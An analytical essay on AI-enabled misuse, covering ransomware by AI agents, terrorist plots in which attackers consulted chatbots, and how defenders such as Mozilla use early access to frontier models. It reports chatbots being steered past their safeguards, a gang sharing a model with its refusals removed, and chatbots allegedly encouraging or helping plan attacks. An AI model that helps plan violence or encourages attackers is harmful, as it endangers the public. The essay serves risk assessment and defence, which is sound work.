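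AI could still be having an effect even though demands are lower. If it cuts the cost of an attack enough, gangs can profit from attacking small companies that were not worth the effort before. The typical demand would then fall even as total harm rose. But gangs might also be lowering their demands because victims have better backups, and these figures are consistent with both explanations.

Sophos (2026) reports that attackers exploited software flaws to get in in 18 per cent of ransomware attacks, down 14 percentage points in a year. One might expect a rise if AI were mainly helping attackers exploit such flaws. Malicious email (26 per cent), phishing (24 per cent) and stolen logins (23 per cent) were all more common. The survey covers past attacks, so it probably provides little evidence about the models released since the summer.

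AI may have changed the speed of attacks more than anything these figures measure. Sophos (2026) found in a separate report that attackers still go through the same steps, but develop and test their tools much faster. Faster attacks leave defenders less time to react to the first alarm.

### A model of ransomware against small companies

Murray and colleagues published their risk model in December 2025, before these cases came to light. In the scenario that human experts assessed, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The groups get in through unpatched software, then steal and encrypt data. The model starts from estimates of what would happen without AI.

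| Quantity | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 (plausible range 1 to 40) |
| Attempts per group in a year | 200 (75 to 500) |
| Chance of getting in | 60% |
| Chance of running the attack software | 50% |
| Chance of gaining wider permissions | 70% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% |
| Chance that the victim pays | About 30% |

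Multiplying the probabilities of the five technical steps gives an 11 per cent chance that an attempt ends in encryption. The chance that it ends in a ransom payment is about 3 per cent. Together, the ten groups would make 2,000 attempts a year, encrypt the data of about 220 companies and collect about 65 ransoms. The full model would give somewhat lower figures, because this calculation leaves out steps that nearly always succeed.

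Some of these estimates are fragile. For the number of groups, the researchers assumed that there are 700 affiliates in all, about 200 of them groups of this size. They assumed that 40 per cent of those groups attack companies this small, and that 40 per cent of those that do both steal and encrypt data. Just under a third of those get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups. A modest change to each assumption changes the answer a lot, so the plausible range is 1 to 40.

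The model still suggests that AI could matter most by increasing the number of attempts. Even an agent that never failed at any of the five technical steps would raise the number of ransoms per attempt only about ninefold, because most victims would still refuse to pay. A group with agents could make ten or a hundred times as many attempts, until it ran out of vulnerable companies or people to supervise the agents, or became unwilling to attract more police attention.

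BabidiGhost suggests that this could happen. In four weeks, one man's agent took control of five times as many servers as the model predicts a group of ten would attack in a year. The comparison is exaggerated, because taking control of a server is only the beginning of a ransomware attack. Still, it casts doubt on the study's finding, based on language models' estimates, that extra attempts per group were not the main reason for higher risk in any of the nine scenarios.

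The study also found that AI slightly lowered the risk of ransomware attacks on large companies. This finding deserves little weight. The language models' explanation was that the AI tools of 2025 might mislead criminals, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower than the original estimates and left out some of the very large losses, which lowered the average for reasons unrelated to AI's usefulness.

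### Is technical skill the bottleneck?

The nine human experts disagreed about whether AI would bring new groups into ransomware. Some argued that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate "is not technical" but persuading an established group to accept you. LockBit, for example, used to ask for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can get. The reply was that victims pay gangs whose names they recognise as a credible threat, and an unknown gang lacks that reputation.

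The experts also disagreed about how AI would affect established groups. Finding and exploiting flaws takes up much of affiliates' time, so an agent that did this work would let them attack more often. But they might not want to, since more attacks bring more attention. Some experts expected AI to help the weaker groups most. Others pointed out that any group in this scenario already has to be fairly skilled, and that the strongest affiliates get the best targets and probably carry out more of the attacks.

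The answers from language models standing in for experts drew the dispute more sharply, with technical expertise on one side and organisation, criminal contacts, tolerance for risk and about $1 million in resources on the other. But all five stand-ins were the same model given different invented careers, so their answers show which arguments are available, not how many experts hold each view. Their estimates of how much AI would increase the risk were also much lower than those of the nine people, in places by a factor of more than ten.

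The Rhysida, 3AM and Aur0ra affiliates in the 2026 cases already had ransomware to use and a gang to publish their victims' names. Agents save such people labour and may extend their skills. None of the users was clearly an outsider, so these cases provide no evidence that AI can turn an outsider into a successful ransomware criminal.

One case in Sophos's review suggests what an outsider's attack might look like. The attacker broke in competently but then used crude ransomware that encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand. Sophos suspects that AI wrote the ransomware, though its evidence is circumstantial. An affiliate of an established gang would presumably have had a program that other criminals had already tested. A newcomer can get code from a model but has to find its faults himself, and in this case they seem to have surfaced during a real attack. IBM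 similarly found that a hacking tool linked to ransomware attacks, and probably written by AI, was less capable than its code comments indicated. The tool worked, but it couldn't rewrite itself as described.

Better models will make fewer such errors, which would weaken technical skill as a barrier. Contacts may matter for longer, partly because AI tools spread through criminal networks. Leaked chats from The Gentlemen show that in April 2026 someone was promoting a modified version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, with its refusals removed, to the group's members. Anyone could have downloaded a similar model, but the members had colleagues who could tell them which one to use.

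## Intent and restraint

Many armed groups could kill more people than they do. Al-Qaeda's branch in Mali, for example, never fired its anti-aircraft missiles at an airliner. If a group holds back because it doesn't want the extra deaths, better advice from an AI model will not make it more dangerous.

### Supporters, sponsors and police attention

Insurgents get recruits, money and warnings from the people around them, and those people may turn to the army if a bomb kills their relatives. Kempkey and colleagues therefore treat a lack of desire to commit a catastrophic attack as a separate barrier from a lack of skill or materials.

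In *Is Islamist Terrorism More Dangerous?* (2009), the political scientist James Piazza noted that some Islamist groups killed far more people per attack than others, so their shared religion could not explain the difference. He found that "strategic" groups, which wanted something definite such as independence or a new government, behaved much like secular movements with the same aims. The deadlier groups were al-Qaeda's affiliates, whose "abstract/universal" goals did not depend on any one population. He found this pattern both across countries and in Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

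Piazza's deadlier category consists of al-Qaeda's affiliates, so it is hard to separate the effect of their goals from that of al-Qaeda's training or beliefs. Levy (2021), in *Lethal Beliefs*, argues that jihadist groups kill more because they hold their ideology more intensely. A 2024 review, *Is Religious Terrorism More Dangerous?*, describes the role of religious ideology as much disputed.

Local support does not restrain every kind of violence. *The Nature of the Beast*, a statistical study of why some terrorist organisations are deadlier than others, found that groups controlling territory killed more people, even though such groups depend heavily on the local population. Their greater strength may explain the result, but a group can often massacre people its supporters dislike without losing their support.

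Diasporas may moderate Islamist groups' violence, according to research by Piazza and the criminologist Gary LaFree reported in HSToday, a security news site. Diasporas can also send money and recruits, so a group with many supporters abroad may be both more restrained and more capable.

Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq shows how this restraint can fail. In July 2005 al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, warned the head of the branch that beheading hostages and attacking Shia Muslims would reduce popular support for the movement. That November the branch bombed three hotels in Jordan and killed about 60 people, some at a wedding. Many Sunni tribes in Iraq turned against the branch and nearly destroyed it, but only after these killings, and the survivors went on to build the Islamic State.

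State sponsors set limits on the groups they support because their enemies may retaliate against them. On 28 January 2024, Iranian-backed fighters killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone. Two days later Kata'ib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia that Iran supports, suspended its attacks on American forces and said its Iranian allies had often objected to the attacks. The statement also helped Iran deny responsibility, so it is weak evidence of what Iran had wanted.

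*The Nature of the Beast* found no clear link between state sponsorship and lethality, as one would expect if sponsors both arm groups and restrain them. AI could weaken that restraint, because a sponsor can refuse to send a missile but can't stop a group from downloading a model. Kempkey and colleagues also worry that autonomous weapons and faster decisions will make it harder for patrons to restrain the groups they support.

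Ransomware gangs want money, and an attack that alarms a whole country attracts more police attention without necessarily earning more. In May 2021, DarkSide, a gang that supplied ransomware to affiliates, was behind an attack that shut the Colonial Pipeline for several days. It then announced that it only wanted money and would check its affiliates' targets in future. Within about a week it said it had lost its servers and was closing. An affiliate who lets an AI agent work unsupervised could attack a similarly sensitive target by mistake, because nobody may notice in time that the network belongs to a hospital or a pipeline.

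### Attackers with nobody to answer to

These restraints barely affect groups that expect the world to end, as Aum Shinrikyo did. They also barely affect attackers who don't claim to act for any living population, because they have no communities to protect and no supporters whom a massacre would shock. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, for example, believed that non-existence was best and that nobody should be born without consenting to it.

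Lone attackers may sympathise with a movement, but they don't need its permission to attack. They carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West in 2024, according to WFIN's *Lone wolf attacks surge in the West as terrorism intensifies globally* (2025). They usually have little help. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) cites a study that classed 52.9 per cent of lone attackers and plotters from 1990 to 2012 as socially isolated.

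Most of the 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks that the European Union recorded in 2025 were by lone attackers or small cells using simple methods, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Some lone attackers seek more advanced weapons. When British police arrested Jordan Richardson in December 2024, they found a handwritten attack plan and the ingredients and instructions for a chemical weapon, as well as a crossbow at his home (UK Defence Journal's *Man from Yorkshire jailed for planning terror attack*). He had the intent and some of the materials, but an intelligence-led investigation stopped him before it became clear whether he could have made the weapon work.

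### Plots in which attackers consulted AI

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), a paper from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, identifies at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The true number is probably higher, because investigators don't always examine a suspect's chats or publish what they find.

In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) found that plotters used AI to learn about explosives and how to avoid detection, to make images of the attacks they had in mind, and to refine their plans in conversation.

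| Case | Reported use of AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Looking up explosives, ammunition and the rules on fireworks | A vehicle exploded outside a hotel and only the attacker died |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Questions about explosives | The bomber died, many people were hurt and the clinic was wrecked |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Months of work on a manifesto and a plan | A 16-year-old stabbed three classmates, who survived |
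| Montreal, August 2026 | Alleged help with planning a school attack | Police arrested a teenager before any attack |
| Charles Thomson, court hearing in November 2026 | Alleged encouragement | Police raided his flat and 80 properties had to evacuate |

AI probably made little difference to the Las Vegas attack. The attacker, Matthew Livelsberger, was a serving special forces soldier, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 886* describes him using ChatGPT to search for publicly available information, which he might have found nearly as easily with an ordinary search engine.

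The Palm Springs bomber, Guy Bartkus, also had human help. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Daniel Park sent him large amounts of explosive ingredients and stayed with him for two weeks, when they ran experiments in a garage. Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus asked about explosives three days before Park arrived, almost four months before the bombing. The answers may have helped him, but the chatbot could not supply the materials.

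The attacker in Finland used a knife, which requires no technical advice. In December 2025, a court convicted him of three attempted murders but found him not criminally responsible because of his mental state, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. If the chatbot contributed, it probably did so by helping him stay committed to the idea for months.

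Encouragement may also have mattered in Thomson's case. A court heard that AI had encouraged him while or after he made an explosive device (Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026)). Unlike uplift in skill, encouragement could create or strengthen intent. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) is sceptical of this effect, arguing that people mostly become terrorists through contact with other people. That argument is reasonable for recruitment into groups, but less reassuring about isolated people who talk mainly to a chatbot.

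Some claims about AI's role are still allegations. In February 2026 an attacker shot many people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. One badly injured child's relatives have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role, according to ASIS International.

Organised groups use chatbots as well. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist movement. Some said the Islamic State's West African branch had used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so its fighters could get over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Some also said their group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI has remained conventional.

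*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) concluded that, in the cases known by September 2025, AI gave attackers no ability that they would have struggled to get another way. Later cases do not clearly change this. The number of plots involving AI will keep rising even if AI adds nothing to them, because more people use chatbots for everything. A better sign of uplift would be attackers succeeding with methods well beyond their training.

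### Would AI lead more people to try?

Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines the adaptability of a human guide with the secrecy of working alone. If so, AI would raise the attempt rate as well as the success rate, because some people who would otherwise have given up or never started would make an attempt.

Chatbots can guide attackers. The Islamic State used to have "virtual planners", members in conflict zones who coached attackers elsewhere by message, and the terrorism researcher Rueben Dass told DW that chatbots have begun to take on such roles. Safeguards don't reliably prevent this. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that American government investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid.

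Attackers who ask other people for help risk being caught. In August 2026 the FBI arrested Jessica Bowie over an alleged plot to bomb the New York State Capitol (Lee, 2026, *Woman Charged in Alleged Plot to Bomb the New York State Capitol*). She had been exchanging messages with FBI informants posing as Islamic State operatives, according to Raw Story's *Disturbing details emerge after FBI disrupts woman's plot to kill lawmakers* (2026). A French extremist, Grégoire Moutaux, offered a Ukrainian soldier €16,000 for rifles, explosives and other weapons, and the soldier reported him to the security service. A chatbot might have let an attacker like Bowie avoid some risky conversations, but it could not have sold Moutaux the weapons.

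Using a hosted chatbot is less secret than the argument suggests. OpenAI reported to the FBI a man's ChatGPT conversations about threats against his former girlfriend, and a court later gave him eight years' probation (IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026)). GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, points out that investigators would have much more trouble observing someone who runs a model on their own computer.

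Klempner thinks the effort of switching to an open-weight model and learning to remove its safeguards would deter many attackers. That may be true of someone starting alone, but DW reports that extremists already share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. They could share a modified model just as easily.

Police also catch plotters who never asked anyone for help. In October 2026 they arrested an Arizona man accused of planning to attack Muslim or Jewish places of worship after others reported him (Vandell (2026), in *Arizona man accused of terrorist plot targeting religious institutions*). AI would not stop such a man from talking, but it might make these warnings rarer if isolated people confided in a chatbot rather than someone who might call the police.

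Kempkey and colleagues are fairly cautious about the size of the effect. They call a near-term rise in the attempt rate a "realistic possibility", which means a 40 to 50 per cent chance on the scale British intelligence uses. They consider a rise "likely or probable", or 55 to 75 per cent, as AI agents improve. These figures are the chances of any rise, however small.

The number of terrorist attacks in the European Union, including failed and foiled ones, fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, while terrorism-related arrests rose from 449 to 486. These figures make it unlikely that AI had a large effect on terrorism there in 2025, but changes in policing or politics could easily hide a small one. Very few of the attacks were of the complicated kind for which advice matters most.

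### Rare intent among many users

People who could cause mass harm very rarely want to. Research by Thomas Hegghammer, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, found that no more than one in nine Western jihadists who went abroad to fight came back to take part in a plot at home. Those men had already chosen violence and often had training, so the proportion among ordinary chemists or biologists must be far lower.

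One objection is that even very rare intent matters when enough people have access to a capable model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion people use AI and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, wants to commit mass murder. If one in 1,000 of those has the necessary skill, there is one capable attacker. If AI raises that share to one in 100, there are ten, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

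The calculation assumes that skill and intent are unrelated. But people who acquire scientific skill usually spend years studying and working with others, and they tend to have more to lose. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the would-be murderers may therefore have the skill today. A tool that gave it to anyone who asked would remove this protection, so the increase could be more than tenfold. However, the same people may also lack the patience, money or laboratory they would need, which AI does not supply.

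Klempner proposes that each time the effort required for a plot doubles, about half of the would-be attackers drop out. The number who remain is then inversely proportional to the effort, so halving the effort would double the number of attempts. If working out what to do is 30 per cent of the effort, and obtaining materials, building and practising are the rest, an AI that removed the first part would leave 70 per cent of the effort, and attempts would rise by about 43 per cent. The rule is probably too simple, but it shows why AI's effect on the number of attempts depends on how much of the effort goes into working out what to do.

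More attempts might not mean many more deaths. People can attack a crowd with a knife or a truck without AI's help, so AI would mostly add attempts at harder methods or draw attackers away from easier ones. A man killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, while the car bomb in Palm Springs killed only the bomber. An attacker who uses AI to try a bomb or a poison instead of a truck may well do less harm. However, a single successful attack with a contagious disease could outweigh all of those failures.

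## How defenders use the time before a capability spreads

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and criminals could not download a comparable model until Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights more than four months later. During those months, selected companies could search their own software for flaws with a better tool than most attackers had. If they fixed a flaw and got the fix onto people's computers in that time, criminals who later obtained a similar tool could no longer use the flaw.

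Preparation time helps only if defenders use it to make changes. The lagging actor still gets the capability, but it may then work on fewer targets. If defenders change nothing, a five-month lead only delays the harm by five months.

### Adaptation and its buffer

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, distinguish between controlling which AI capabilities exist and spread, and adapting to the ones that do. Adaptation means reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing how far it has spread. They compare it to road safety in Britain, where people kept driving but speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian collisions after an earlier rise.

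They divide adaptive measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, which correspond roughly to the three quantities in the formula for expected harm.

| Kind of measure | What it mainly lowers | Example for an attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Attempt rate | International agreements that help police trace and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Success rate | Finding and patching flaws in the grid's software |
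| Remedy | Severity | Backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid |

Early access to a frontier model helps most with defence. Remedies depend on it much less. A hospital's backup generator, for example, works whatever caused the power cut. Governments can therefore start preparing remedies long before they know exactly what a future model will be able to do.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. This cycle can be very slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, but the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

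In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She argues that any given capability gets cheaper over time. A policy aimed at the most advanced models has to cover only a few large developers at any time, but more people can reach a fixed level of capability each year, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She concludes that governments can't withhold such a capability indefinitely and should prepare for its spread.

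Toner's buffer begins when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasts would therefore give defenders more time without restricting anyone. Defenders may also gain time after the capability spreads, because a group has to learn how to put a downloaded model to use. The Islamic State, for example, began flying drones in 2013 but first killed someone with one in 2016. Ransomware affiliates can put a new model to use much faster, since they already have almost everything else they need.

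### Firefox in April 2026

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tried using AI to find security flaws for several years. Older models raised too many false alarms, and a false report takes a model seconds to write but an engineer much longer to check. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the later improvement partly to better models and partly to software that requires a model to produce a test demonstrating each flaw, which filters out most of the guesses.

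The work grew out of a collaboration in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Anthropic reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Mozilla then built its own bug-finding system around Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got early access.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

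| Source of the April bugs | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
| Mozilla's other methods | About 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview found almost three quarters of the bugs. Two of those that Mozilla has described were 15 and 20 years old, so years of searching by people and automated tools had missed them.

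Even with the model's help, more than 100 people contributed code, and others checked reports, tested fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla saved time because its system was already running when Mythos Preview arrived. An organisation that starts building such a system only when it gets access will spend part of its lead on setup.

The 423 fixes probably prevented far fewer than 423 attacks. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 as high-severity, but an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection. Mozilla generally doesn't check whether someone could exploit a bug, because it would rather spend the time fixing more bugs.

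One of Mozilla's older design changes to Firefox may have been worth more than many individual fixes. Outside researchers had found several ways to break out of one of the browser's protective layers, all using the same general method. Mozilla changed the design so that the method would no longer work, rather than fixing each one separately. According to Mozilla's logs, the AI models tried this method many times in 2026 and failed. A design change like this can stop attacks that use flaws nobody has found yet.

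### When a fix gives away the flaw

Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix as soon as Mozilla publishes it, but users may not receive it until later. The time in between is called the patch gap. Attackers have long been able to work out a vulnerability from its fix, but this used to take scarce expertise.

Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this work. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, they gave the model only information that was public when that version came out. The model built a working attack on each one. Visiting a prepared web page would have been enough to expose files on a user's computer. The fastest attack took 12 hours to build.

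Each attack cost $1,000 in computing, not counting preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment to run them in. A newcomer's first attack would therefore cost much more than $1,000, though each later one would be cheap. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked.

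The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. So six months after the large clean-up in April, Firefox still had at least one unknown flaw that helped a freely available model succeed. Newer code may have introduced it, but Mozilla had also said, when describing the April work, that it had not found every bug.

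Keeping source code secret doesn't prevent models from turning security fixes into attacks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 security fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built eight complete attacks from them. Ament and colleagues have not tried this with open-weight models, but they expect the threat to grow as those models improve.

### Finding, fixing and installing

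Finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix each take time, and early access to a frontier model mainly speeds up finding flaws. Mozilla sped up fixing them by assigning more than 100 people to the work. How quickly users get the fixes then depends on how often Mozilla releases updates and how soon users install them.

The lag between open and closed models gives little protection between the time defenders publish a fix and the time users receive it. Defenders might have a lead of several months to find a flaw, but once they publish the fix, an attacker with an older model may need only a day or two to use it to exploit the flaw. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow.

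Finding flaws faster also makes it more dangerous to install updates slowly. Suppose an organisation always installs updates 30 days after release. If the software's maker fixes 25 flaws a month, the organisation has about 25 published but unpatched flaws at any time. If the maker fixes 423 a month, the organisation has about 423, and would have to install updates within two days to get back to 25. The software contains no more flaws than before, but attackers now have clues to about 17 times as many of them.

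Many organisations cannot install updates within two days. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that critical infrastructure can go years or even decades without patches. Some systems must run continuously, some depend on old software to work with other equipment, and some use programs whose makers have gone out of business.

Hurrying can also do damage. Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, reports that bank executives and America's National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused outages. This account is second-hand, but the problem is familiar. If a bank spends a week testing a fix to avoid an outage that could cut customers off from their money, those customers remain exposed to the flaw for that week.

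Software makers can shorten the time between a fix becoming public and its release. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release faster, and not publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. These measures don't help organizations that are slow to install updates, such as a hospital that does so twice a year.

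Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but the project's results are hard to judge from that count. The number of fixes that users had installed by the end of August would better measure how well defenders used their lead.

### Colombia's missing shield

Colombia has had since 2018 to prepare for drone attacks. In 2026 President Gustavo Petro's government launched a National Anti-Drone Shield, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion. The shield had not been built when Petro left office in August.

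The new government says the project was not financially or technically viable. Defence Minister Jorge Eduardo Mora said in November that there had been no structured project and no secured funding, only "paper-based studies and false promises", according to ABC News. He has a political reason to blame his predecessors, but his own government is still looking for a better way to buy a counter-drone system. In November, drones killed four soldiers on patrol in Tibú, near the Venezuelan border.

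Camilo Mendoza, the retired air force major, blames slow procurement. Armed groups can act at once because they need no lengthy contracts and nobody oversees them. But if the shield was as poorly planned as Mora says, the delay may have saved Colombia from spending $1.8 billion on something that wouldn't have worked.

Defenders need to absorb technology just as attackers do. Mozilla controls its own code and can copy a finished fix to hundreds of millions of users at almost no cost. To defend against drones, Colombia has to buy equipment, train people to operate it, choose which towns and patrols to protect, and change the equipment when the armed groups change their drones. A longer warning would not have removed any of these tasks. AI might help the army compare designs or detect drones, but the government would still have to agree on a plan and pay for it.

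### Where a lead helps least

A lead is probably least useful against a contagious disease. Developers can test a software fix in days, while a vaccine needs clinical trials, factories and people to give the injections. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that biology favours the attacker, because developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen and many viruses still have no cure. The pathogen also spreads by itself. If cases doubled every week, responding ten weeks later would mean dealing with about a thousand times as many.

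Toner thinks defenders can sometimes use the newest model against attackers who have an older one, for instance to design vaccines against viruses that the older model helped to engineer. Some people argue that defenders can always do this, but designing a vaccine is only the first step in producing one, and defenders may not know which virus to prepare for.

Most of the biological measures Toner suggests therefore don't depend on a frontier model or on guessing the right virus. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, monitor disease more widely, develop treatments that work against many viruses, and build factories that can quickly increase production. She also suggests better screening of orders for DNA and other key materials. Toner is not a biosecurity expert and offers the list only as a sketch. Projects like these take years.

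She argued in 2025 that the buffer for novices making known pathogens with AI had already begun, because models that would help them do it were clearly foreseeable. More than a year later, DNA screening is still uneven.

Defenders have one advantage in biology, because attackers also need a long time to use what they download. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack to show what a group with limited expertise can do, and warn that similar groups could do much worse with AI. But Aum's attempts to use bacteria failed for years, and the beginners in Active Site's trial rarely completed the whole sequence of laboratory tasks. The time a group needs to learn could help defenders more than the few months between closed and open models, though nobody can measure how much of that time is left.

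### Limiting the spread

Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer to keep the most dangerous capabilities from ever reaching terrorists. They would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, but restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI that can help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure in the restricted category.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a three-part policy they call nonproliferation. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and track where the chips go, and the chips could shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. AI companies would guard their model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. They would also build safeguards into their models. Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping weights safe from a rival superpower is implausible, but they consider theft by a superpower less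 dangerous than publishing weights that could help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction.

Toner objects that controls on a fixed level of AI capability would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She contrasts this with nuclear nonproliferation, which works because a bomb needs a lot of highly enriched uranium. If the required amount and enrichment kept falling, anyone with a large enough plot of land would eventually have to be watched because of the natural uranium in the soil.

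In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation can delay a capability's spread by a few months at most. To delay it longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones, which would give them lasting power over what people can build and publish. Nonproliferation would also depend on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it. They compare such controls with the American government's attempts to restrict encryption. Courts and officials eventually lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

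Mozilla's experience in April showed that a few months can still be valuable. The objection about cheaper training is more convincing for the 2030s than for now. Insurgents and criminals rely on a small number of companies to publish weights, so they would have to wait longer if those companies did. But the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American rules do not apply.

Chip controls might limit how many copies of a model a lagging actor can run, but they would do less to keep the model from that actor, who can rent the necessary chips. Safeguards help only while a developer hosts the model, and some are weak even then. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

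### Building resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, to become central to managing AI's risks. They call it the most neglected defence today.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is optimistic about software partly because of history. Automated tools that anyone could download have long been able to find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained a great deal from these tools because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The essay acknowledges that such transitions can be painful, citing a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. It warns that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies will be at real risk from AI. It recommends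 paying security experts to find flaws in these organisations' systems as well as in technology companies' products.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience. A president can give orders to a few AI companies, but protecting thousands of hospitals and water systems requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting the companies can also feel fairer, since they created the risk.

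This explanation gives a reason to doubt their own policy, because if governments are bad at this kind of work, telling them to do more of it may achieve little. Colombia had an obvious threat, and public support for a response would have been easy to justify, but it still built nothing. Toner accepts that adaptation could fail if several threats arrive at once, if infrastructure is too hard to overhaul, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that have already spread much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer.

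The two camps partly agree on near-term policy. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and Kapoor and Narayanan think restricted access might help in the short run. They differ from Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about whether controls can last. If controls can't last, the delay is wasted unless people use it to prepare. The case for lasting controls is strongest where preparation helps least, as with an engineered pandemic, and weakest for flaws that a software maker can fix in a week.

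### Who gets the model first

Staged release is a compromise in which a developer gives a new model to trusted defenders before everyone else. Bernardi and colleagues recommended it in 2024. According to Just Security, Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with 11 founding partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and 40 other organisations. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

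Defenders who aren't selected for early access have to wait. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to its model. Z.ai had a commercial interest in making this argument, as Anthropic has in warning about GLM-5.3.

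In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe complains that defenders lost access to the best model just as attackers gained one nearly as good that nobody could monitor. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Mythos 5 was unavailable for about two weeks in June 2026 after a dispute between Anthropic and the American government over a way around the model's safeguards. The government then restored access for roughly 100 vetted American organisations.

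Saxe is right that restricting access for a long time makes little sense once attackers have similar capabilities. But defenders without access still had useful tools. Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to find many software flaws before it had Mythos Preview, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a cyberattack.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

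Delangue's description fits defenders such as Mozilla, which can turn a better model into hundreds of fixes within weeks, while Papadatos's fits others, such as the Rhysida affiliate's victims, who had left well-known weaknesses open. Early access to Mythos Preview would have done little for those victims because they had not used the protection they already had.
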